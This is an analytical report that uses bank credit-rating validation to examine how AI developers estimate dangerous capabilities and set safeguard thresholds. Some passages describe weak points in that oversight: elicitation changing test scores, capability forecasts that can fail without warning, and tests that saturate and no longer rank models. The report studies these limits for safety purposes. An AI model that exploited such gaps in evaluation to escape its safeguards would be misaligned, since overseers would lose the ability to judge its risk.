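# Ranking quality and calibrated probabilities in estimates of dangerous AI capability

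## Rating borrowers and rating AI models: the basic ideas

Credit rating means estimating how likely a borrower is to stop paying. Banks rate the people and firms they lend to, and since the mid-2000s international rules have let many banks use their own ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold against their loans. Developers of the most capable AI models now make similar estimates. Before releasing a model, and sometimes before training it, they try to judge whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and they base their precautions on the answer.

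In both fields, an estimate can rank cases correctly by risk and still be far off about how likely the bad event is. It can also get the overall frequency right without showing which cases are riskier. Bank supervisors have required banks to check for both faults for about twenty years. AI developers have no such routine and far less data on which to build one.

### From a borrower's file to a probability

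When a firm asks a bank for a loan, the bank starts with facts about the firm, such as its equity capital and sector. A statistical model fitted to the records of earlier borrowers combines these facts into a single number, the score. If the bank has too few past defaults to fit a model, or the loan is large or complicated, a credit expert rates the firm by judgement under a standard procedure. The Deutsche Bundesbank's *Approaches to the validation of internal rating systems* (2003), which draws on a survey of German banks, describes a mixture of the two methods as the most common arrangement, with the model proposing a rating that the expert can correct.

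The bank then uses the scores to sort borrowers into rating grades, treating all borrowers in a grade as equally risky. Supervisors from many countries set common standards through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its *IRB approach* (IRB stands for "internal ratings-based") requires at least seven grades for companies, governments and banks that have not defaulted, plus one for those that have. The bank assigns each grade a probability of default (PD), which is its estimate of the chance that a borrower in the grade fails to pay within a set period, usually one year.

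The simplest way to estimate a grade's PD is to use the share of its past members that defaulted. Some statistical models produce a probability for each borrower directly, and the bank averages these over the grade. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* (Tasche, 2006) details a third method, which uses Bayes' formula. A small example of this method is useful because it separates two inputs that are easy to confuse.

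Suppose 2% of borrowers default, and a certain band of scores contains 10% of the future defaulters but only 2% of everybody else. Out of 10,000 borrowers, 200 will default and 9,800 will not. The band contains 20 of the defaulters and 196 of the others, so its probability of default is 20 out of 216, or about 9.3%. If a recession doubles the overall default rate to 4% and the score still separates good borrowers from bad equally well, the band will contain 40 defaulters and 192 others, and its probability of default will rise to about 17%. The ranking of borrowers is the same in both cases. To turn that ranking into probabilities, the bank also needs the overall default rate, which it has to get from somewhere other than the score.

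### Why the size of the PD matters

Banks use ratings to price loans and calculate capital, and both calculations require the probability of default (PD) itself. The order of borrowers would be enough if banks used ratings only to decide which applications to review first.

The Basel Committee's *Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the reasoning. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the PD, times the amount outstanding at default, times the share of that amount the bank will fail to recover. For a loan of 100 with a PD of 1% and a 40% loss on default, the expected loss is 0.40 a year. The bank treats this as a cost of doing business and covers it through interest and provisions. But losses vary, and in a bad year many borrowers default together. Banks hold capital to absorb losses above the expected level, and the Committee designed its formula to require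 enough capital that these losses would exhaust it in only about one year in a thousand.

The illustrative figures in the Basel Committee's *Application guidance* show how the formula's result depends on the PD. For a corporate loan of 100, with the same 40% loss and two and a half years to run, a PD of 0.1% leads to a capital requirement of about 2.1, at the standard minimum ratio of 8%. A PD of 1% leads to about 6.6, and a PD of 10% to about 13.7. So a bank that uses 0.1% for borrowers whose true PD is 1% holds less than a third of the capital it should, even if it has ranked all its borrowers perfectly. The Deutsche Bundesbank gives this as the reason to take a systematic underestimate of PDs seriously. The Basel rules, as published by the Bank for International Settlements, also forbid banks to enter any PD below 0.05% in the formula, except for loans to governments. This minimum raises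 the lowest PDs without changing the order of borrowers, except by creating ties at the bottom.

### Ranking quality and calibration

Ranking quality is how well a score places cases where the event happens above cases where it does not. Bankers and statisticians also call it discrimination or discriminatory power. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the event should happen in about 2% of the cases given a probability of 2%.

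The invented bank in the table below has 3,000 borrowers in three grades, and 60 of them default during the year. The last three columns give three sets of PDs the bank might have estimated beforehand.

| Grade | Borrowers | Defaults | Accurate PDs | The same PDs times ten | Average rate for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 2% |
| B | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| C | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% | 48% | 2% |
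| Defaults implied | | 60 | 60 | 600 | 60 |

Multiplying every PD by ten does not change their order. Grade C is still the worst and grade A the best, so any measure that depends only on order will give the inflated PDs the same score as the accurate ones. But every PD is now wrong, and the bank would prepare for 600 defaults instead of 60. A loan officer deciding whom to call first can use the inflated PDs just as well, but they are nearly useless to the people who set prices and capital.

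If the bank instead gives every borrower the average PD of 2%, the predicted total of defaults is exactly right, but the PDs no longer rank the borrowers. The total also stays right only while the mix of borrowers stays the same. If a competitor offers cheaper loans to the borrowers in grade A and they leave, the bank keeps 2,000 borrowers, of whom 58 default. That is 2.9%, so the bank's PDs are now too low, although no individual borrower has become riskier.

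Tasche observes that a bank that had found the true PD of every grade would also have the correct ranking, since sorting the grades by PD would sort them by risk. But calibration grade by grade doesn't guarantee that the grades separate the borrowers much, so a separate check on ranking is still useful. The flat 2%, for example, can be treated as a rating system with one very large grade whose PD is correct. The Basel Committee addresses this problem separately, by requiring a minimum number of grades and forbidding banks to concentrate their borrowers in a few of them.

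Supervisors therefore ask for both properties. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) divides the validation of PDs into two stages, first checking discriminatory power and then calibration. The chapter on the subject, also by Tasche, states that these "are different tasks". The volume gives its authors' views and is not binding. The Committee's rules, which become binding once national regulators adopt them, make the same two demands by requiring that a bank be able to "rank order and quantify risk".

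In Britain the regulator spells the pair out. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Validation* chapter expects a bank to set itself standards for "accuracy of calibration (ie whether outcomes are consistent with estimates)" and for discriminative power, "the ability to rank-order risk", and to have a process that establishes whether its rating systems meet them. It also expects the bank to lay down beforehand what it will do if a system fails. This last requirement is easy to skip over, but a bank that decides what counts as failure only after seeing the results can nearly always find a reason to keep its model. (The regulator's newer statement on internal ratings, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS4/24* (2024), takes effect in January 2027 and has a validation chapter of its own.)

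### Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities

AI developers start from tests as well. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something that would raise the risk of severe harm. Some evaluations are automatic, such as a set of questions about laboratory biology. Others need people, either experts who probe the model for weeks or novices who take part in an experiment comparing attempts at a task with and without the model's help. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how the Forum's members turn the results of such tests into a verdict.

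Developers often begin by comparing the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer infers that the new one is safe enough too. This argument from rank order takes little work, but it depends entirely on the earlier judgement about the older model. If the comparison is inconclusive, developers can test for a specific skill whose absence holds attackers back, or simulate a large part of an attack and measure how much more often people succeed when they have the model. The simulation yields a rate, which is closer to a level of risk than a ranking is. But this is the rate of success in an experiment, which is still quite different from the chance that anybody will carry out an attack in a given year.

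The verdict matters because the developer has promised to act on it. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models; Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all issued one. These frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons.

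A threshold is somewhat like the boundary between two rating grades, since a model that crosses it is treated differently. But a bank assigns each grade a probability of default, which it can compare a year later with the share of borrowers who defaulted. A threshold describes what a model can do. The developer has judged that an unprotected model with that ability would pose an intolerable risk, but the threshold includes no frequency that anyone could later compare with events.

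Even the choice of event is not obvious. A developer could estimate the probability that a model has reached the threshold, which further testing may settle within months, or the probability that somebody uses the model to cause a catastrophe, which everyone hopes will never happen. A good track record on threshold crossings would be little evidence that the estimates of catastrophe are accurate.

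### Assessing this model and forecasting the next

The discussion so far has been about testing a model that already exists. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) distinguish this from forecasting, where developers must infer a future model's abilities from those of present ones. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, and they are sceptical about how much tests can establish in either case.

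When an existing model completes a task, it has shown that it has the ability, but when it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out. Bringing out a model's abilities is called elicitation, and it can change test results a great deal. Barnett and Thiergart cite a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A test score is therefore a lower limit on what the model can do, and the upper limit has to be estimated. Banks have no real counterpart to this problem. A bank's score for a firm may be inaccurate, but the way the bank uses its questionnaire doesn't affect whether the firm defaults.

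A capability forecast is a prediction of what a model will be able to do, made before anyone can test it. Developers want such forecasts because safeguards take time to build. They usually look for precursor abilities, which are milder skills that should appear before the dangerous one, and act when those appear. The safety buffer is the gap between the capability level that triggers action and the level thought to be dangerous. This method works only if precursors exist, can be measured, and appear early enough. Barnett and Thiergart object that nothing guarantees these conditions. The buffer could be narrower than the developer assumed, so that the dangerous ability appears between rounds of testing, or a common cause could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time.

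They conclude that evaluations cannot reliably forecast specific future capabilities. Their argument establishes that such a forecast can fail without warning, but not how often. Measuring the failure rate requires recording forecasts and comparing them with what the models turn out to do. Bankers call this comparison backtesting, and the Basel Committee requires banks to do it for every grade at least once a year.

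Even banks find it hard to estimate reliable probabilities of default. They have thousands of borrowers and a settled definition of default, yet ten yearly default rates count as a long series in lending, according to the Basel Committee volume of 2005. An AI developer has only a handful of models, each built differently from the one before, and almost no catastrophes from which to estimate a base rate. It may still be able to say with some confidence which of its models is the most dangerous. It is much less clear whether the developer can put a trustworthy probability on the danger, though some safety decisions may not require one. We therefore need to ask which decisions about AI models can rest on a correct ranking and which need a probability. We also need to ask how a company that ties its safeguards to capability thresholds should check that its forecasts are good enough for those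 decisions.

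## Which decisions need an order and which need a probability

When a developer decides whether to add a safeguard to a model, the estimate of the model's risk matters only if a different estimate would have changed the decision. It therefore helps to know the risk estimate at which the decision changes. Weather forecasters have a simple way to find this threshold, because the people who use their forecasts have to decide whether to grit a road based on the chance of ice.

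### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* presents the cost-loss model, in which one decision-maker faces one possible bad event. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens. An unprotected decision-maker loses L if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | C | C |
| No safeguard | L | 0 |

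When an event has probability p, going without a safeguard causes a loss of L on a share p of occasions, or pL on average. Using the safeguard costs C every time, so it is cheaper whenever p exceeds C/L. If a safeguard costs 10 and prevents a loss of 1,000, the cutoff is 1%.

Low cutoffs are common. Richardson lists estimates from studies of real decisions: 3% for protecting drying raisins, 2 to 5% for orchards, 1 to 12% for loading extra fuel onto aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. Doctors use the same logic but count harms and benefits slightly differently. In 2013, American guidelines recommended statins for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was above 7.5%. This cutoff implies that treatment helps somebody who would otherwise fall ill about 12 times as much as it harms somebody who would not, according to *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility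 of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021).

The rule assumes that C and L are in the same units, that the decision-maker cares only about the long-run average, and that the safeguard always works. If the safeguard stops only half of the losses, the cutoff doubles, from 1% to 2% in the example. Caring only about the average is harder to defend when one loss could be irreversible, and a developer averse to such losses should act at a lower probability than C/L.

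The rule uses only the product of p and L, so underestimating L by a factor of five has the same effect on the decision as underestimating p by a factor of five. This report is about p, but the size of an AI catastrophe is hardly better known than its probability.

### Three models and a cutoff of 1%

Suppose a developer has three models, and each could cause a loss of 1,000 in the coming year. The true probabilities are 0.2%, 0.8% and 3%. A safeguard costs 10 per model. Without safeguards, the expected losses are 2, 8 and 30, so only the third model is worth safeguarding, and the lowest possible expected cost is 2 + 8 + 10 = 20. But the developer doesn't know the true probabilities and has to act on an estimate.

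| Estimate | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Safeguarded | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3% | Model 3 | 20 |
| Right order, five times too low | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.6% | None | 40 |
| Two safest models swapped | 0.8% | 0.2% | 3% | Model 3 | 20 |
| Average for all | 1.33% | 1.33% | 1.33% | All | 30 |
| Two riskiest models swapped | 0.2% | 3% | 0.8% | Model 2 | 42 |

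If the estimates rank risks perfectly but are all too low, the developer safeguards nothing and pays twice what it needed to. Ignoring the estimates and safeguarding everything would have been better, at a cost of 30. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, a 2026 paper on medical predictions, explains that systematically low estimates can do worse than treating everybody if the cutoff is below the average risk, and systematically high ones can do worse than treating nobody if the cutoff is above it. The first case applies here, since the cutoff is 1% and the average risk is 1.33%.

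Swapping the two safest models does no harm, because both belong below 1% and stay there, but swapping the two riskiest is worse than having no safeguards at all. A measure that counts misordered pairs would give both estimates the same score, because each has exactly one pair of models in the wrong order.

If the order is right and every estimate is off by the same factor, the developer still safeguards only model 3 as long as its estimates are more than a third of the true values and no more than 1.25 times them. A needless safeguard on model 2 wastes 2, while a missing safeguard on model 3 adds 20. More generally, a needless safeguard can waste at most C, and a missing one can cost up to L − C, which is 99 times as much in this example.

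A developer that distrusts its own estimates can use this asymmetry. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) addresses where to put the cutoff when forecasts may be off by some known amount. One option is to lower it. Suppose the developer acts at 0.25% instead of 1%. If its estimates are five times too low, it safeguards model 3 and pays 20, which is 20 less than it would pay with the 1% cutoff. If its estimates are accurate, it safeguards models 2 and 3 and pays 22, which is 2 more. The gap between the two cutoffs is a safety buffer in units of probability. To choose its width, the developer needs some idea of how wrong its estimates could be.

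### Calibration at the cutoff

A decision that depends on a cutoff requires each estimate to be on the same side of the cutoff as the true risk, which is a much weaker requirement than calibration at every probability. If the cutoff is 1%, for example, the decision is the same whether model 3's risk is 3% or 6%.

Mishra and colleagues prove a result about medical risk scores that put patients in the right order. Among all scores that keep this order, treatment decisions do the most good exactly when the score is calibrated at the treatment cutoff. If the cutoff is 7.5%, for example, then 7.5% of patients with that score should go on to have the event. The other scores can be miscalibrated without affecting anyone's treatment. The result assumes the order is correct and applies to a single cutoff fixed in advance.

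Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) propose a related measure, "cutoff calibration error", in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* They observe that a doctor rarely cares whether a risk is 73% or 74% but does care whether it is above 80%, if treatment starts there. For each range of forecasts, such as everything above 80%, they subtract the number of events that the forecasts implied from the number that happened, and divide by the total number of cases. The error is the largest such gap, ignoring its sign, over all possible ranges. If it is small, a person who acts at any cutoff does nearly as well as the best rule that respects the order of the forecasts.

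The measure also needs less data than the more common *expected calibration error*, which requires forecasts to match observed frequencies at every forecast value. Rossellini and colleagues show that in many practical cases this error can't be estimated reliably. The problem is worse for an AI developer, who would have to spread a handful of observations over the whole scale from 0 to 100%.

Tiny errors in a probability can lead to wrong decisions near the cutoff. In an extreme example, an event happens in 75% of cases, and a forecaster who always gives it 75% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives slightly more than 75% when the event will not happen and slightly less when it will. The two sets of forecasts are almost identical, but anyone who uses the second set and acts only when the forecast is above 75% will be wrong every time. Real forecasts rarely fail this way. Still,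 a tiny error can change the decision for a model near the cutoff, while a large one may be harmless for a model far from it, so a developer should spend most of its effort on the borderline models.

### How a calibrated estimate can hide a dangerous model

In the table above, the flat estimate of 1.33% is calibrated: across many groups of models like this one, 1.33% of the models would cause the loss. The developer overspent because the estimate didn't show which models were safe. If the true risks were instead 0.2%, 0.2% and 2.3%, a calibrated flat estimate would be 0.9%, just under the cutoff. The developer would then safeguard nothing, at an expected cost of 27 instead of 14.

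*What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a blog post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, mainly argues that calibration is a property of averages. A calibrated probability matches how often the event happens across all the cases given that number, but individual cases in the group can have very different risks.

The post's example is an image classifier that is right half the time, with a second model estimating how likely each answer is to be correct. The user wants to pass doubtful images to a human. If the second model gives every image 50%, it is calibrated, but the user can't tell which images to pass on. If it correctly gives half the images 60% and the other half 40%, the user can keep the first half and get 60% accuracy on it. With a calibrated split of 80% and 20%, accuracy on the kept half rises to 80%. All three models are equally calibrated,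 so the improvement comes entirely from ranking quality.

Calibration still helps with individual decisions. Someone who safeguards a model whenever its calibrated estimate exceeds C/L does at least as well on average as they would by safeguarding every model or none. Even the flat 0.9% estimate met that standard, since safeguarding all three models would have cost 30, but the perfect ranking with probabilities five times too low did not.

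The second half of the argument, which matters more for AI, is that decision-makers don't need calibration if they can observe outcomes. A bank with records of past defaults can try every cutoff on its raw scores and keep the most profitable one, whether or not the scores are probabilities. In the image example, an overconfident model that gives 90% to the good half and 70% to the bad half works well once somebody has checked some answers and set the cutoff at 80%. Without checked answers, the user has to trust the stated probabilities. A user who wanted 80% accuracy would then keep every image, because the stated average is 80%, but get only 50%.

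AI developers have no outcome data on catastrophes, so they can't tune a cutoff by checking which released models caused one. They have to rely on the stated probability of catastrophe instead, but they would need the same missing data to verify it.

### Four kinds of safety decision

Some safety decisions about AI models require more from an estimate than others. The table sorts four common decisions by what they require and applies two of the faulty estimates from the three-model example to each.

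| Decision | What the estimate must get right | Effect of levels five times too low | Effect of swapping the two safest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing out scarce testing | Order | None | With room for two models, the wrong second choice |
| "No riskier than a model already released" | Order, plus a sound reference model | None | Wrong verdict if one of the two is the reference |
| Triggering a safeguard | Level at the cutoff | Misses the dangerous model | None |
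| Weighing total risk against benefit | Level throughout | Expected loss of 8 instead of 40 | Right total, wrong for single models |

A developer whose biology experts have time to test only two of three models needs to know only which two rank highest. The shortage of ventilators in early 2020 posed a similar problem. *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) argues that calibration matters less than ranking in such a shortage, because the number of machines sets the cutoff. It compares this to standing in line, where it makes no difference how much earlier the person ahead of you arrived.

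For example, emergency doctors use the HEART score to judge how likely a patient with chest pain is to have a serious cardiac event. *Time-stratified HEART score discrimination and calibration in emergency chest pain* reports a good AUC of about 0.83, but only 81 events for every 100 that the score's probabilities implied. According to the paper, the results support continued use of the score with its usual fixed cut point, but doctors who act on the probabilities themselves could admit patients unnecessarily.

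A developer still has to rank by the right quantity. Kent and colleagues point out that ventilators should go to the patients who would benefit most, who may not be the sickest. Likewise, if everyone agrees that model 3 needs a safeguard, further tests of model 3 won't change that decision, but tests of model 2 might change its decision because it is close to the cutoff. The developer again needs levels to see that model 2 is close to the cutoff.

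A ranking is also no substitute for an alarm, because it always puts someone first, even on a hospital ward where every patient is fine. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* proposes ranking patients by risk so that staff can see the most urgent first, but it explicitly says that the list should not replace alerts for emergencies such as a rapid fall in oxygen.

If a developer was right to release model 2 without a safeguard, a correct ranking that puts model 1 at lower risk is enough to justify releasing model 1 without one too. The developer needs a probability to decide about model 3, because the ranking shows only that model 3 is riskier than model 2. Its probability of having the dangerous capability could be 0.9% or 30%.

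Errors can also accumulate when each newly released model becomes the reference for the next. Suppose the tests cannot detect a 25% relative increase in risk. If the original reference model's risk is 0.8%, six further releases that each looked "no riskier" could bring the risk to about 3%. Comparing every new model with the original avoids this, as long as the original's own risk has not changed. It may well have changed, since a model's risk depends partly on what attackers know and which other tools they have.

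**Triggers.** This is the case worked out above. The capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks are triggers too.

A developer or a government may want to know whether a whole set of releases is worth its risk. Errors in the individual estimates can cancel in the total, so the flat estimate of 1.33% still gives the right expected loss of 40. Usually somebody also has to decide whether to release each model, and then the errors no longer cancel. A release worth 5 breaks even at a risk of 0.5%, and one worth 50 breaks even at 5%. Because the cutoff varies by model, the estimates have to be right over the whole range.

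### The Brier score

When many cutoffs matter, a single grade for the whole set of forecasts is useful. The usual one is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by misstating their beliefs, so statisticians call the score "proper".

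Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability and resolution are averages over groups of cases with the same stated probability, weighted by group size. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and its event rate, the share of its cases that had the event. It measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's event rate and the overall rate, and a high value is good. Uncertainty, which no forecaster can change, is the overall rate times one minus the overall rate.

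The invented bank from the previous section had three grades of 1,000 borrowers each, with default rates of 0.2%, 1% and 4.8%. Its three sets of PDs get these scores:

| PDs | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 0.0192 |
| Times ten | 0.0650 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 0.0842 |
| 2% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |

The inflated PDs have the same resolution as the accurate ones and score worse only because they are less reliable. The flat PDs are perfectly reliable but have no resolution. Resolution is similar to ranking quality, but it doesn't depend on whether the groups are in the right order. If the bank mixed up the labels of its best and worst grades, resolution would stay the same because the groups would still differ in their default rates, but reliability would get worse.

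Zhu and Ebert, who work on verifying weather forecasts, note that a forecaster can in principle always correct reliability afterwards by relabelling the probabilities to match what happened. Relabelling can't improve resolution, which is a reason to build a forecasting method around resolution first. This only applies if enough outcomes will arrive to correct the probabilities later, as they do every day for weather services.

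The differences between the Brier scores in the table are small, though. The accurate PDs separate borrowers whose risks differ by a factor of 24, yet they score only 0.0004 better than the flat 2%. A bank that gave every borrower a PD of zero would score 0.0200, hardly worse than the flat estimate. The same problem appears with the three AI models, where probabilities five times too low double the developer's expected cost but raise the expected Brier score by only 1.6%.

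*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) explains that every proper score is a weighted average of the losses from acting at each possible cutoff, and that the Brier score weights all cutoffs equally. Cutoffs below 2% therefore count for 2% of the total weight, even if every user of the forecasts acts there. Richardson gives an example from European forecasts of heavy rain, which occurred on 2% of occasions. The forecasts scored 0.06 on a skill measure based on the Brier score, where 1 is perfect, and 0.65 on a measure based on ranking. They were valuable mainly to people with low cutoffs, and the Brier score averages those people's results with everyone else's.

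The logarithmic score, another proper score, gives about 25 times as much weight to a cutoff of 1% as to one of 50%. But it becomes infinitely bad if a single event happens to which the forecaster gave no chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four sets of solar flare forecasts, and the Korean space weather agency's set has an infinite logarithmic score even though it beats Trinity College Dublin's on the Brier score. The economist Reinhard Selten found such a harsh penalty unacceptable. It is arguably about right for forecasts of catastrophes, since the worst mistake a forecaster can make is to rule out a catastrophe that then happens.

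A developer with one trigger can measure the loss at its own cutoff and doesn't have to choose between these scores. But given the same outcome, that loss is the same for any two forecasts on the same side of the cutoff, so a developer that expects its costs to change should also measure the loss at neighbouring cutoffs.

### Are probabilities of AI catastrophe usable at all?

The discussion so far assumes that somebody can estimate p, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor deny this for the worst outcomes. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for human extinction caused by AI.

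Insurers can estimate the probability of an accident by induction from past accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no such reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is informative about losing control of a superintelligent system. Deduction from a theory works for asteroids, because physics connects the many small impacts on record to the large ones nobody has observed, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and governance. That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or higher, and a quarter of the forecasters put it close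 to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a systematic overestimate of very small risks from forecasters' track records. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, identifying the better forecaster with confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score, or a trillion using the Brier score.

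That conclusion is too strong. The calculation uses overall scores, which rare events barely affect, as the bank example showed. Checking only the forecasts of 1% is much faster. If somebody gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none of them happens, the 1% is doubtful, because the chance of seeing no events would be only about 5% if it were right. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million would quickly fail this check. But the check requires a few hundred events of the relevant kind, and for extinction there are none. The argument therefore depends mostly on the missing reference class, which is a serious problem.

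Under the cost-loss rule, someone with a cutoff of 1% or higher would make the same decisions with either forecaster, but someone with a cutoff of 0.01% would act every time if they relied on the forecaster who never goes below 1%. Cutoffs that low arise when the possible loss is enormous, which explains why Narayanan and Kapoor worry that inflated estimates will lead governments to drastic measures. They add that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet that standard.

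The main reply is that a decision implies a view of the probability even if nobody states one. A government that rejects a safeguard costing C, which would have prevented a loss of L, has acted as if the probability p were below C/L. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point, asking how, if the forecasts are so unreliable, the two can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. Such policies have no net cost, so they are justified at any probability, but deciding on any other safeguard requires some view of p.

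The reply establishes less than its supporters may hope. An implied probability is only a bound, and it may reflect a different view of C or L instead. Nor does the need for a number make anyone's number good. But writing the cutoff down does show where the disagreement matters. If C/L is 0.1% over the same period, the median AI expert and the median forecaster in the tournament would both support the safeguard, although their estimates differ by a factor of eight. If C/L is 5%, both would reject it. Only between 0.38% and 3% does it matter which of the two is right. (Strictly, p should be the risk that the particular safeguard would remove, which is smaller than the total risk they were asked about.)

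Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy and allow that forecasts may help companies, which narrows the dispute for AI developers. They also accept forecasts of milestones, such as performance on a benchmark, because these come up often enough for forecasters to build a track record. But they worry about how the milestones are defined. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that estimate, but the question defines parity by graduate exams, which they think makes the answer nearly useless for policy.

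Crossing a capability threshold is also a milestone, but choosing where to put the threshold still involves a probability of catastrophe. A developer that requires a safeguard only above a certain level of ability has in effect judged that the risk passes C/L at that level.

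## What today's safety frameworks ask of a capability estimate

Developers seldom write down the probability behind a capability threshold. They could instead state how much risk they will tolerate and derive the threshold from that. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the two approaches. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may become. For example, a developer could decide that its model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

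### Limits on ability and limits on risk

The argument for risk thresholds is that harm is what people want to prevent. A developer that limits harm directly can check whether it is being stricter about biology than about hacking. It also has to respond when the world changes, for example when attackers get better laboratory equipment.

Capability thresholds have the practical advantage that a developer can test for them before release. Koessler and her co-authors thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to decide most cases, so they recommended that a developer first set a risk threshold, use it to choose a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on the capability threshold for its decisions.

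Turning a risk limit into a capability threshold is hard because the threshold depends on how many groups will attempt an attack. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 0.1% chance per year that its model enables a biological attack, and expects five groups a year to try. The model may then add at most 0.02 percentage points to each group's chance of success, so the developer should set the threshold at the level of capability that adds that much. If 50 groups try, the limit is 0.002 points, and a developer that expected five would have allowed ten times too much, however good its tests were.

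Under this scheme, the developer needs only an estimate that is accurate at the threshold for day-to-day decisions. It needs a full probability when it chooses the threshold and whenever circumstances have changed enough to reconsider it. In practice, the published frameworks mix the two approaches and often describe the risk only in words.

### Anthropic's policy, clause by clause

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, because it believes that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the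 pace.

Anthropic's policy still has capability thresholds, but each now comes with an argument that a developer should be able to make. For the lower of two thresholds on chemical and biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This attaches a qualitative risk threshold to the capability threshold, but Anthropic doesn't define how large an increase in likelihood is significant.

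Different clauses of the policy need different things from an estimate:

| What Anthropic has to judge | What the estimate must get right |
|---|---|
| Whether a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed | Order, and roughly the size of the gap |
| Whether its protections match those of careful competitors | Order across companies |
| Whether a model can significantly help people with basic training make known weapons | Level at a cutoff |
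| Whether AI progress has doubled its pace because of AI | Level at a cutoff, measured or forecast |
| How much absolute risk remains after safeguards | Full probability, with severity |
| Whether benefits justify the risks | Full probability, with severity |
| How much risk its models add to that from other developers | Difference between two probabilities |

The last row is harder to estimate than it may seem. If the risk from all developers is 5.0% without Anthropic's models and 5.2% with them, the company's share is 0.2 percentage points. If those two risks are estimated separately and each estimate is off by up to 10% of its value, the calculated share could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 1.2 points. Anthropic would do better to estimate the difference directly, by asking what an attacker could do with its model that they couldn't do with anyone else's. The policy requires the company's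 board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve a risk report if this kind of comparison plays a major role in the decision to proceed.

The higher weapons threshold is more precise than the lower one. It is met if a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for comparison, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed from one release to the next.

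Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had passed the lower threshold but not the higher one. That judgment is enough to choose between two sets of safeguards, but not to estimate how long the company has before a later model passes the higher threshold.

### When tests can no longer rank models

A framework must require at least a ranking of models by capability, and even a ranking requires tests that can distinguish between models. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an internal model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Two models that both get nearly full marks on such a test look equal, even if one is far more capable.

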